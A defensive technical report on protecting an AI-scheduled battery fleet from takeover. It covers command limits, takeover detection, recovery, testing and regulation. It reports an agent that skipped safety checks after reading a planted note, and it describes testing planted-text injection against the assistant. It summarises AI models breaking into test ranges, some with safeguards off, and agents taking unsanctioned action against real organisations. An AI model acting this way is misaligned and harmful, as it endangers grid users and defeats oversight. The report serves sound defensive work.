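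A gate also needs its own source of data. In Xia's test with falsified readings, independent meters cut the share of unsafe requests approved from 95% to about 3%, but also led the gate to reject 22% of the safe ones. Widening the safety margin worked less well than using independent meters. With a margin of 1% of the nominal voltage, the gate still approved 22% of the unsafe requests and rejected every safe one, though all the safe requests in the test were close to the limit.

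The check must also be compulsory. Xia let language-model agents decide whether to consult the independent meters, and they usually did. But after reading a planted note that called verification unnecessary, one model approved two unsafe requests without consulting a meter.

The example operator probably lacks the data to simulate the whole regional grid, so it can start with a gate that covers its own grid connection and the streets where many of its homes are. It can ask the grid company for current limits everywhere else.

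### What slow limits cost

The speed limits conflict with a battery's main commercial advantage, its almost instant response. Suppose the grid battery is idle when the South Australian price jumps to the cap of AU$20,300 per MWh. At 10 MW per minute, it needs ten minutes to reach full power, during which it sells 8.3 MWh instead of 16.7 MWh. If the price then falls again, the limit has cost the operator about AU$170,000. On an ordinary evening the loss is negligible, because the battery can sell the same energy a few minutes later.

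Random delays also inconvenience customers. BEAMA, a British trade association for equipment manufacturers, has asked the government to minimise the delay for car chargers. An average wait of five minutes makes little difference to a car that charges overnight, but a fleet operator that has promised the grid company 200 MW at 18:00 has to send the command at 17:50. The delay also applies at the end of the event, so the homes deliver about the same amount of energy over a slightly longer period.

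Frequency reserves are the hardest case for the rate limit because they may have to respond within a second or two, and the limit allows a change of only 0.17 MW in one second. One solution is to leave the fast response to automatic functions in the inverters. An inverter can measure the grid frequency at its own terminals and adjust its power according to a stored curve, without waiting for a command. The rate limit then applies only to remote setpoints.

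Suppose the operator sells 40 MW of reserve on a 50 Hz grid. The inverters add power in proportion to the fall in frequency f:

extra power = 40 MW × (50 − f) / 0.5

At 49.8 Hz they add 16 MW, and at 49.5 Hz they add the full 40 MW. When the frequency is too high, they reduce output in the same way. To keep this reserve available, remote setpoints have to stay between −60 and 60 MW. This also reduces the largest swing an intruder could command from 200 MW to 120 MW.

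The Common Smart Inverter Profile lets a server change the points on the curves that set how a battery responds to grid frequency, and choose which curve is active. A curve with the wrong slope would make the battery push the frequency further from its normal value. The site controller should therefore accept only a short list of curves that engineers have tested, and changing that list should require someone on site.

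Some services cannot run locally, such as those for which the grid operator sends a new target every few seconds. For these, the asset's operator could exempt a narrow band from the rate limit, such as 20 MW above and below the scheduled power. An intruder could then move power by 40 MW at once within the band, raising the total change possible within three minutes from 150 to 190 MW. The asset's operator can weigh that extra 40 MW against the revenue from the service, and on a small grid it may decide to leave the service to another provider.

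## Detecting a takeover and regaining control

The example operator's limits on speed give it about ten minutes before a takeover of all its equipment moves 500 MW. That time is useful only if somebody notices the takeover. The takeover of a small dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, went unnoticed for four hours.

On 7 April 2025, intruders used a Norwegian dam's remote control system to open a valve. They released 500 litres of water a second until the owner stopped them, according to ArcticToday's *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*. About 7,200 cubic metres escaped, causing no harm. The dam serves a fishery and is not part of the power grid, according to Antoniuk's *Norway police believe pro-Russian hackers were behind April dam sabotage*. The river could have carried 40 times as much water. *National Threat Assessment 2026*, from the Norwegian police security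 service (PST), calls the attack unsophisticated and says it attracted attention mainly because a pro-Russian group publicised it on social media.

Four hours without detection would be far more serious at the example operator, because an intruder could drain and refill the grid battery in that time. At the dam, a flow gauge with its own alarm would probably have revealed the open valve within minutes.

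### Signs of a takeover

Most signs of a takeover appear only when someone compares two records that should agree.

| Sign | Records to compare | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Command with no matching AI decision | Site controller's command log and the AI's decision log | An engineer sent it by hand |
| Power that differs from the setpoint | Accepted setpoints and an independent meter | A tripped inverter or a full battery |
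| New account, role or firewall rule | Today's list and the approved changes | A new contractor whose paperwork is late |
| Changed limits, fallback settings or firmware | Daily read-back from each device and the stored copy | An update |
| Silent devices | Time of each device's last message and the internet provider's fault reports | A broadband failure |
| Connection between devices that should not communicate | Recorded traffic and the list of permitted connections | A technician's laptop |

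To let the operator compare the commands a site accepts with the AI's decisions, the AI numbers each decision and sends it to a log on a separate machine. The site controller logs the same number with each command it accepts. A small program then looks for commands that have no matching decision or a different setpoint from the one the AI chose. This catches an intruder who sends commands from elsewhere with a stolen credential. It misses an intruder who controls the AI's server, because they can invent matching decisions. It also misses one who has misled the AI, because the AI did make the decision. To catch these intruders, the operator can run a second copy of the optimiser on another machine, with a different price feed and independent meters, and investigate large differences between the two copies' decisions.

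Under the rate limit, the grid battery takes six minutes to follow a setpoint change from 20 to 80 MW. The program should therefore compare the meter reading with the power expected at the time of the reading, or every large setpoint change will set off an alarm.

In Poland, some signs of the attack were visible three weeks before it caused damage on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska found that on 8 December the attackers changed settings on operator-screen computers at some wind and solar farms and added a firewall rule called "Microsoft Update". Comparing the firewall rules with the approved ones would have exposed the addition despite its harmless-looking name. The corrupted firmware that the attackers later installed also reported a version number that none of the affected farms used.

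The early intrusion at the larger heat plant took place mostly during business hours, so an alarm for logins at night would have missed most of it.

People who run equipment every day may notice things that no program checks. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the American electricity industry security centre E-ISAC and the training organisation SANS, advises security staff to ask plant operators about odd events, because intruders may send test commands while they learn a system. A battery run by AI may have nobody to ask, so the example operator could have an engineer read the previous day's schedule each morning and follow up anything that seems strange.

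### Takeovers that look like faults or trades

When the turbine at the smaller Polish heat plant stopped at about 7:00 on 29 December, a contractor was doing maintenance there. The staff assumed the contractor's engineers had made a mistake, which was reasonable because mistakes are far more common than attacks, and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because the agency knew of similar events elsewhere. It advises companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. *Need for continuous increased vigilance and heightened preparedness*, from Norway's petroleum safety regulator Havtil, makes the same request and mentions a second Norwegian incident that resembles the one at Bremanger.

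A takeover of a battery is harder to recognise, because its owner expects it to switch between charging and discharging for reasons that are not obvious. Suppose the grid battery discharges at 60 MW for half an hour from 15:00, when the price is $90 per MWh, although evening prices are usually around $200. The AI may have predicted a windy evening with low prices, the price feed may be wrong, or an intruder may be emptying the battery within its limits. The power meter readings would be the same in each case. If the AI logged no decision to discharge, the operator should suspect a stolen credential. If it logged one, the operator can use the second optimiser to check whether the decision makes sense with other data.

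An intruder who wants money could stay hidden for much longer. Suppose false data costs the operator $1,000 a day, and the operator's daily income already has a standard deviation of about $10,000. The uncertainty in the average over n days is $10,000 / √n, so the loss takes 400 days to reach twice that uncertainty. Comparing the income with what the second optimiser would have earned at the same prices removes most of the variation. If the remaining standard deviation is $1,000, the loss reaches twice the uncertainty in four days.

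### False alarms in a fleet of 40,000

If the example operator checks each home gateway once a day, and the check wrongly flags one healthy gateway in 1,000, there will be 40 false alarms a day, or 14,600 a year. If thieves take over four gateways a year and the check catches all of them, only about one alarm in 3,650 will be real. At 15 minutes per alarm, staff would spend ten hours a day investigating, and each real alarm would involve an intruder in control of 5 kW.

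It makes more sense to watch the number of alarms. If false alarms are independent of one another, their daily number has a standard deviation of

√(40,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 6.3

If an operator investigates only when there are more than 60 alarms in a day, false alarms alone will trigger an investigation less than once in two years. If an intruder changes the settings in 100 homes and the check catches 90 of them, the day's total rises to about 130 alarms and the operator notices that day. An intruder who changes the settings in ten homes would probably remain hidden, but could shift only 50 kW of power.

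False alarms often share a cause, however. A storm can cut off a whole town's broadband and silence thousands of gateways at once. The operator should count silent gateways separately from changed settings, and check with the internet provider which of the silent ones an outage explains. It should not blame the weather for the rest, since the Polish attacks took place during snowstorms.

A daily check is too slow to catch a sudden reversal, so the operator can compare the fleet's total power with its last command every few seconds. If each of the 40,000 homes differs randomly from its expected power by about 1 kW, most of the differences cancel out, and the total is off by only about 200 kW (√40,000 × 1 kW). Hot weather and other conditions that affect many homes at once add more error, so a practical threshold might be 5 MW, which would still catch 500 homes switching from full discharge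 to full charge. Some of the readings should come from the grid company's meters.

### Stopping the AI or the whole channel

Stopping only the AI is the milder choice because staff keep their screens and can load a fixed schedule. This is enough if the AI is acting on a false price feed or a planted instruction, but it does not stop an intruder who has stolen a credential and can send commands without the AI.

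Cutting the whole channel stops both kinds of takeover, but it also leaves staff without remote control. If they cannot tell within about a minute which kind they face, they should cut the channel, provided the equipment changes gradually to its fallback state. An unnecessary cut may cost an evening's income, while a takeover could do much more damage.

The homes are an exception if the harmful commands come through the manufacturer's cloud. Cutting the operator's own connection would then shut out the operator and leave the intruder in control. The operator should instead keep its connection and call the manufacturer. The contract therefore needs to include an emergency number and specify who may stop the cloud service at night.

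A mass disconnection can disturb the grid. Suppose all 300 MW is discharging at 18:30 when staff cut the channel. If everything stopped at once on the island of Ireland, the loss would be 60% of the largest the grid plans for, and the frequency would initially fall by about 0.33 Hz per second. With the gradual fallback described earlier, the loss is 43 MW in the first minute, and the grid company has ten minutes to replace the full 300 MW. If the batteries are supplying power, staff should warn the grid company before cutting the channel. If an intruder has set them to charge, stopping them helps the grid, so staff can call afterwards.

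The danger is greater if many companies react to the same warning. If ten companies of this size learnt of a flaw in a shared product and abruptly disconnected 300 MW each, the total would be 3,000 MW, the largest sudden loss that continental Europe plans for. The companies therefore need to agree with the grid operator on the order in which they would disconnect.

Disconnecting a network can also stop services that the equipment depends on. In *Trusselvurdering og tiltakspakke 2024*, a presentation by the Norwegian energy security team KraftCERT, Nodeland and Seljemo warn that uncertainty during an incident can lead companies to shut down or separate systems that need each other. They also call a perfect preventive shutdown a public relations nightmare, presumably because nobody can see what it prevented.

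*CI Fortify* (2025), from ASD's ACSC, asks operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate vital OT for three months while maintaining their services. Many sites would have small problems long before then. For example, if a site controller normally gets the time from the office network, its clock could drift by six and a half minutes in three months, enough to make the controller reject valid commands. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* recommends finding and removing such dependencies in advance, and keeping a printed copy of the isolation plan.

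### The response in order

| Step | Finished when |
|---|---|
| 1. Move the equipment to its fallback state | Independent meters show the power approaching zero at the expected rate |
| 2. Cut the channel | A harmless test command no longer arrives |
| 3. Revoke credentials | Every system rejects the old ones |
| 4. Confirm that the intruder is gone | Staff have found and closed the way in, and can explain all traffic since |
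| 5. Restore known-good settings | The read-back from every device matches the offline copy |
| 6. Reissue keys | Devices accept the new keys and reject the old ones |
| 7. Reconnect in stages | Each stage has run for a set time without an unexplained alarm |

Staff send the fallback order first because it needs a working channel. If they cut the channel first, the equipment may keep following an intruder's stored commands, for up to an hour under the limits suggested earlier. But an intruder on the operator's servers could cancel the fallback order, so staff should cut the channel after a minute even if the meters show no change. A one-way link can still carry meter readings off the site, so staff can see what the battery is doing.

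Staff should simultaneously revoke every credential the intruder may have seen. If they revoke them one by one, the intruder can use the remaining ones to create new accounts. An access token issued just before the revocation may still work until it expires, which takes up to 15 minutes at the example operator.

Before restoring settings, staff must decide which backup to trust. The attackers in Ukraine had access for more than six months before they acted, so a company that kept only 30 days of backups could have restored the intruder's changes along with its own settings. The example operator should keep at least one copy a month for a year or more, and compare each with the list of approved changes. It should also store the hashes of firmware and installation files offline, so staff can check the files before using them.

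The operator creates new keys after the restoration, because an intruder who still controlled a machine could copy any key created on it. The operator may not need to replace all 40,000 home keys. If those keys never left the gateways' secure chips and the intruder had access only to the server, replacing the server's key is enough.

The operator could reconnect in stages, starting with readings only, then letting an engineer charge or discharge the grid battery at up to 10 MW. After that it could add 40 homes for a day, then one group of 5,000 homes each day. If an intruder has remained hidden, they could use the first full group to cause a swing of only 50 MW. The operator should reconnect the AI last, and for the first few days an engineer should send its proposals by hand.

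### Recovery with the intruder still inside

At the smaller Polish heat plant, the attackers were active from about 5:30 to 10:10 on the day of the damage. The staff began the recovery at about 7:30, so for more than two and a half hours they were on the same network as attackers who could have stopped the turbine again.

The staff reset the three locked controllers to their factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups, which shortened the outage but deleted the controllers' logs. Siemens, the manufacturer, confirmed that the logs were unrecoverable. Before leaving, the attackers opened the plant's control screen, probably to check the effect of the attack, and then damaged the cellular controller they had used to get in. The staff tried and failed to reset it, and a laboratory later recovered nothing from it.

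CERT Polska therefore had to reconstruct the attack from records held elsewhere. The mobile network company had connection logs, and the plant had logs of its own network traffic. The attackers had reset the wind farm's cellular router, but its older software did not erase the list of logins. The cellular controller had not been exposed to the internet, although the investigators first thought it had.

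The staff were right to restore the plant first, because it heats homes in winter. If they had had spare controllers, they could have installed those and kept the originals as evidence. Before starting repairs, they could also have unplugged every outside connection, including the grid company's cellular link, which would have shut the attackers out even if nobody knew how they had got in. An operator can make unplugging these connections the standard response to any unexplained stop that affects several devices.

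### Running the equipment by hand

On 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an American government account based on interviews with the companies' staff, describes how the intruders opened circuit breakers remotely. The companies believe the intruders used genuine credentials.

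The intruders also tried to prevent recovery. They erased computers and scheduled the backup power supplies of some servers to switch off. They corrupted the firmware of communication devices at the substations, so staff could not close the breakers remotely even from a working computer. They flooded the call centre of at least one company with thousands of calls, according to E-ISAC and SANS.

One of the companies reported that 30 substations were disconnected for three hours from about 15:35. Behr and Sobczak (2016) report in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* that crews across the three companies restored power by hand within six hours, using manual controls from Soviet times. Dragos, a company that sells industrial security, says in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that people often mistake this speed for a defensive success. It credits the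 operators' practical knowledge instead. The computer systems took much longer to recover, and two months after the attack the companies were still working under restrictions.

ICS-CERT advises owners to plan for a control system that is working against the safe operation of the plant. At the grid battery, a technician should therefore be able to turn a switch that makes the equipment ignore remote commands, and then set the power at a panel. Running the battery on a simple schedule, such as charging at noon and discharging in the evening, would still earn most of the usual income.

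Nobody can run 40,000 home batteries by hand. While the batteries are in their fallback state, the operator cannot sell their combined 200 MW and may have to buy power to meet its commitments.

Staff will stay able to schedule the grid battery by hand only if they practice, so the example operator could run it without the AI for one day a month. If a good day earns $36,000 and a schedule written by hand earns 10% less, each practice day costs $3,600 in lost revenue.

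### What to prepare

The attackers disabled 14 devices at the smaller heat plant, seven of them converters, so one spare of each type might not have been enough. The example operator should keep the most spares for devices whose firmware attackers can overwrite remotely, because a factory reset may not repair them. It should load the right program and settings onto each spare and test it in the plant in advance.

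Storing logs elsewhere takes little space. If each home gateway sends a 1 kB record every five minutes, the whole fleet produces 11.5 GB a day, or 4.2 TB a year. The log server should have accounts separate from those for the rest of the network. It should keep the records for at least a year, since the first suspicious activity at the larger Polish heat plant came nine months before the attack.

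Telephones may fail too. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that CISA wants operators to assume that telecommunications, the internet and suppliers are unreliable in a crisis. The grid battery's technician therefore needs written instructions on when to drive to the site without being called.

The operator also needs a time target, measured from the first harmful command until independent meters show that the equipment is returning to its fallback state. A target of three minutes would limit the change in power to about 150 MW and give staff roughly a minute each to notice, decide and act. A duty engineer asleep at home could not respond that quickly, so the operator can either staff a control room day and night or let software start the fallback when the signs are clearest, such as a change of more than 20 MW with no matching decision.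 An intruder might trigger the automatic fallback on purpose, but the equipment would still change slowly enough for the grid company to respond.

The Norwegian energy regulator, NVE (2025), offers 20 rehearsal scenarios for small and medium-sized power companies. The example operator should time its rehearsals at night and at weekends, with whoever is on duty.

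## Testing the defences and meeting legal duties

The equipment needs testing as well as the staff, because a protection described in the manual may not be active on the device. At the Polish wind and solar farms, for example, the signature checks were unused. The example operator should run an acceptance test before it pays for a system.

### An acceptance test

The time limits below are suggestions that fit the operator's target of stopping a takeover within three minutes.

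| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked credential | Revokes the scheduling AI's certificate while the AI has a connection open | The site controller refuses the AI's commands within 60 seconds; the AI's last access token fails everywhere within 15 minutes | Live |
| Oversized command | Sends "charge at 100 MW" at 18:00 straight to the site controller, with a valid credential | The controller refuses and logs the command; an independent meter shows no change | Replica, then live with a small limit |
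| Cut link | Unplugs the site's network link during a five-minute command to discharge at 20 MW | Power holds until the command expires, then falls to zero over two minutes | Live |
| Planted text | Puts instructions into the emails, fault reports and web pages the assistant reads | No token, tool call or setpoint goes beyond the permission table | Replica |
| Altered firmware | Offers a device an update with one changed byte, then an old version with a genuine signature | The device refuses both | Replica |
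| Unexplained command | Sends a 1 MW setpoint that matches no AI decision | An alarm reaches the duty engineer within 60 seconds | Live |
| No AI | Switches off all AI for five days | Staff keep the battery within its limits and deliver the energy already sold | Live |

The tester keeps a connection open in the first test because TLS checks certificates only when a connection starts. A program whose certificate has been revoked may therefore keep sending commands for hours over a connection that is already open. The operator should repeat this test for a contractor's account, an engineer's account and a home gateway.

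The oversized command has to bypass the energy management system, because a refusal there could hide a missing limit at the site. The tester should also try values on both sides of each limit. With a cap of 20 MW on evening charging, the controller should accept 20 MW and refuse 21 MW. On the live battery, two engineers can lower the cap to 2 MW for the test and send a command for 3 MW, so that if the limit fails, the grid supplies only 1 MW more than it should.

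Testing with planted text checks whether the assistant's permissions hold even when the text fools the assistant. If a tester tries 300 texts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). A more conclusive test replaces the language model with a short program that calls every tool, requests every scope and attempts everything the permission table forbids. This program behaves like an assistant that an outsider has completely misled, so every forbidden attempt has to fail.

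The test without AI lasts five days because some problems take time to appear, such as a rota running out of trained people. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The test costs the example operator $18,000, at the $3,600 a day estimated earlier for a hand-written schedule. The test for the homes checks whether all 40,000 return to their fallback state and whether the operator can cover the missing 200 MW.

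### Replica or live equipment

A replica of the grid battery needs a site controller, one inverter, a battery management system, a relay and the cellular device, with a simulator in place of the cells and the grid. The operator can use its recovery spares for this hardware if staff reload and check them afterwards. The test setup also needs a few home gateways.

Network scans, simulated intrusions and tests that change firmware or protection settings should be run on the replica. According to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), even an unsuccessful attack on live industrial equipment could interrupt service.

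If an AI plays the attacker, the replica also needs to be completely isolated from the internet. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one security challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

The operator has to test cutting the link, revoking credentials and switching off the AI on the live system, because a replica cannot reveal a forgotten cable or a contractor who doesn't answer the phone. It can do the shorter tests at noon and at low power, after warning the grid company and with a technician on site.

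The operator can test a sample of the homes. If 300 gateways chosen at random all pass, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet (400 homes with a combined 2 MW) would fail. The sample has to include every model and firmware version, because a fault in one version would affect all the homes that run it.

### How capable AI attackers are

*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a trial that the American consultancy Booz Allen ran in its Virginia laboratory. The target was an isolated imitation of a factory, with hundreds of devices, real industrial controllers and a robotic arm. Booz Allen gave the AI models only the boundaries of the networks. The models achieved all eight goals, and in the last test they took control of the arm and moved it, under rules that required a person to approve any physical action first. In one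 run, a model went from the outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

The imitation factory had firewalls, separate network zones and security software on its computers. These slowed the models or raised alerts, but the models often found another route. Protection on the devices themselves had some effect. One controller at first refused a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so a site that has secured both should be harder to attack than this factory was.

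Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises security for industrial equipment, and alarming results help the company find customers. They also help Frenos, a security company that tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. The models received information about a target and had to plan the steps towards a goal. In 2,520 attempts to write a complete plan, three models succeeded about 90% of the time, Sabin reports. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Frenos did not name any of the models, so nobody else can check the ranking.

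These plans were not tested against live defences. The low scores are also limited reassurance, because an attacker can try repeatedly. The best American open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in 5.2% of attempts. If attempts are independent, 44 of them give a 90% chance of at least one good plan, although the attacker still has to recognise it.

Tests by the British government's AISI are more useful for judging the trend, because AISI has no security products to sell. Its industrial test range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack in seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that the newest models as of February 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and never more than three. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish, although AISI noted that it got stuck on the office-computing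 parts of the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed all seven steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defences, and the models started with access to the network.

AISI then built a better-defended range called Zero Energy. Despite its name, it imitates a research company's office network and contains no industrial equipment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their misuse safeguards switched off, broke in on every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

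Zero Energy's defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automatic security software. But the network had no staff or AI to respond to alerts, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is therefore weak evidence about a network with a control room that responds to alerts, but strong evidence that an attack on an office network with good passive defences can now cost $168. Many operators connect their energy management system to such a network.

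### How often to test

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows 1.6-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in a year (2^(12/4.7)), and models released since have exceeded the trend. An operator that hires testers once a year would spend most of the year relying on a test against much weaker attackers than those it now faces. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

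The best models are not available to everyone at first, which gives owners some warning. In AISI's tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, but AISI has since found a narrower gap. The operator should therefore assume that criminals will soon be able to run models, without safeguards, that are as capable as those only the leading laboratories can run today.

Attackers still mostly use old weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September and that none of the weaknesses they exploit is new. Frequent simple checks will therefore probably prevent more attacks than a rare and elaborate test. A reasonable timetable for the example operator is:

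| Interval | Test |
|---|---|
| Daily | Read back limits, fallback settings, firmware versions and firewall rules |
| Weekly | Check from outside which addresses respond; send one unexplained command |
| Every three months | Revoke a credential, cut the link, and let the strongest available AI attack the replica |
| Yearly | The whole acceptance test, including five days without AI |
| After a change | Every test whose result the new model, firmware, contractor or connection could affect |

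In the trial at Booz Allen's laboratory, a fast attacker took 16 minutes to reach the control zone. The quarterly attack on the replica should therefore also measure how long the first alert takes to reach a person. If the alert takes half an hour, the command limits have to contain the attack by themselves.

### The Stormbreaker testbed

The operator also has to test its own AI, and a vendor's benchmark score is a poor substitute. Most benchmarks compare models on a fixed set of tasks, but how an AI operates a battery also depends on its instructions, its tools and the data it reads.

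Stormbreaker is a testbed that varies these conditions. CESER (2026), the US Energy Department's office for energy security and emergency response, developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and announced it in July 2026. It tests language models and agents in simulated power systems and OT, in two main ways:

- **Configuration transfer** changes one or more parts of the setup, such as the prompt or the tools, and measures the effect. The example operator could keep its assistant's model and instructions the same, add one tool, and count how often planted text now leads to a forbidden request.
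- **Limit discovery** makes a task harder until the AI fails. The operator could falsify one meter reading, then two, then five, and find out when the assistant starts to propose unsafe schedules.

Owners can use the testbed to test an AI as a defender or an attacker. CESER intends it for utilities, grid operators, technology suppliers and laboratories, which must contact the office to arrange a demonstration or collaboration.

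Stormbreaker extends an earlier testbed, Mjölnir, that CESER launched in April. Users upload a model that supports energy operations or planning, and Mjölnir measures how easily an attacker can manipulate it or extract private data. Mjölnir would suit the forecasting model behind the example operator's optimiser. Neither testbed can replace the acceptance test, because a model that resists every manipulation may still run on a site with an open maintenance port.

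### What a certificate shows

Vendors often answer security questions with a certificate for IEC 62443, the international family of standards for industrial control systems. Its parts cover different things, so a buyer should first ask which part the certificate is for.

| Part | Subject of the assessment |
|---|---|
| 2-1 | The owner's security programme |
| 2-4 | The working methods of an integrator or maintenance contractor |
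| 3-3 | The security functions of a complete system |
| 4-1 | How a manufacturer develops and corrects its products |
| 4-2 | The security functions of one component |

Parts 3-3 and 4-2 use four security levels. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources. A product can have a different level for each of seven groups of requirements, such as authentication or system integrity, so a product advertised as "level 3" may reach that level in only some of them.

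The level on a component's certificate describes what the product can do when configured correctly. The standard has a separate term for the level a site has achieved. An accurate certificate confirming that the Polish terminal units could check firmware signatures would not have stopped the attackers from loading their firmware.

AI also weakens the assumption behind the step from level 2 to level 3, which is that few attackers have knowledge of industrial systems. In Booz Allen's trial, the models managed without any guidance about OT. The example operator should therefore aim for level 3 in the zones that control the grid battery, even if it expects only ordinary criminals.

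A component certificate usually does not cover the manufacturer's cloud service, the site's network or the AI's permissions. It also applies to particular versions, so the buyer should check how it covers later updates. ISO/IEC 27001, another common certificate, shows that a company manages information security systematically within a scope it chooses, which may be only the head office. With either certificate, the buyer should ask for the scope statement, the product version and the configuration the assessor tested.

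### Which laws reach the example operator

Security laws for the energy sector set thresholds by plant power, company size or product type. The table shows how the rules would apply to the example operator if it worked in each place.

| Rule | Who it covers | Grid battery, 100 MW | Home fleet, 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American CIP standards | Mainly generation above 75 MVA at one site, connected at 100 kV or more | Yes, in the lowest tier | No |
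| EU NIS2 directive | Energy companies with 50 staff, or with turnover and balance sheet both above €10 million | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
| EU electricity cybersecurity code | Companies whose failure would seriously affect cross-border electricity flows | If the authority selects the operator | If the authority selects the operator |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products, whatever their size | Through its suppliers | Through its suppliers |
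| EU AI Act | AI used as a safety component in electricity supply | Probably not for scheduling | Probably not for scheduling |
| British security rules for essential services | Generation of 2 GW; under new legislation, control of 300 MW of smart appliances | No | No, 100 MW short |
| Lithuanian remote access law | Solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kW | Yes | No |

**North America.** The CIP standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) are mandatory for the high-voltage grid. A control centre that operates at least 1,500 MW of generation in one interconnected grid is in the medium tier, which has detailed rules on access, monitoring and recovery. The example operator's battery is in the low tier, which has fewer duties. Since 1 April 2026, the standards have required low-tier owners to be able to identify and disable a vendor's remote access and to detect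 malicious traffic over it. Owners of inverter-based plants of 20 MVA or more connected at 60 kV must register with NERC, but registration does not by itself bring a plant under the full CIP standards. Home batteries connect to local distribution networks, which the standards do not cover.

Member states had to put the NIS2 directive into national law by 17 October 2024, and many were late. The directive names aggregators and storage companies, which must manage risks, including those from suppliers, and plan for recovery. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. For medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is at least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

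An operator with 30 staff could still be covered. If every day were as good as the $36,000 day in the earlier example, the grid battery would earn about $13 million a year, and its value would probably put the operator's balance sheet above €10 million. A company of 30 people that commands the same homes but owns no equipment could stay below both financial limits. Governments can include smaller companies whose failure would endanger the public, but they have to identify them first.

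The **electricity code** has been in force since 13 June 2024. Under it, national authorities select "high-impact" and "critical-impact" companies using an index of how badly an attack on each company could affect the grid. The code comes closest to the estimate of harm described earlier because it considers effects on the grid. On the Irish grid, the authority would have good reason to select the operator, because the operator's full reversal exceeds the planned loss.

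**The Cyber Resilience Act.** Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties start on 11 December 2027. New products must then have secure default settings and receive security updates for at least five years, or longer if people normally use them for longer. The law also covers any cloud service that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work, which makes it the most useful of these rules for the homes. Only the reporting duty applies to products sold before 11 December 2027, so the law does little for the 40,000 batteries already installed. If the operator sells a gateway under its own name, the law treats it as the manufacturer.

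The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The provider must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and protect the system against manipulation. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A learned model that decides whether to disconnect overheated cells is probably a safety component, but an optimiser that decides when to sell power probably isn't. The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology makes a similar distinction.

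Britain's existing rules cover generators of 2 GW or more. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, adds companies that can control 300 MW or more through smart appliances. The detailed duties depend on further regulations, so an operator near the threshold should check when the duties start. The example operator controls exactly 300 MW, but the rule is aimed at appliances such as chargers, heat pumps and home batteries, so the grid battery probably does not count towards the threshold. The government's proposed load control licence could cover smaller fleets.

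### How a large fleet escapes the thresholds

A single site would need 15,000 home batteries to reach the CIP threshold of 75 MVA, and no site has that many. The example operator has 40,000, but the standards do not add together batteries spread across a city. An attacker who holds the operator's server key can reach all of them, wherever they are.

The British threshold is better because it adds up the devices' rated power, but it counts each company separately. Two companies with 200 MW each would both fall below the 300 MW threshold, even if they used the same manufacturer's cloud and an intruder there could control all 400 MW. A threshold based on rated power also understates the effect of batteries, which can swing by twice their rating when they switch from full charging to full discharging.

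Lower thresholds would burden small companies. A company with 500 home batteries controls 2.5 MW. It could hardly afford a full compliance department, and its failure would not noticeably affect the grid. Product rules avoid this problem because the manufacturer does the work once for all the devices it sells. Since 1 August 2025, the EU has required many internet-connected wireless devices, which can include home batteries with Wi-Fi, to have protection against network misuse and data theft. Britain has banned shared default passwords in most connected consumer products since 29 April 2024. These rules set minimum security for each device but do not limit how many devices one server may command.

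### Restrictions on foreign suppliers

Lithuania has gone furthest in limiting manufacturers' remote access to the controls. Since 1 May 2025, new solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kW may not give remote access to their control systems to suppliers from countries that Lithuania regards as a threat, including China. Existing sites had until 1 May 2026 to comply. Owners may still buy Chinese inverters, provided somebody else controls the connection.

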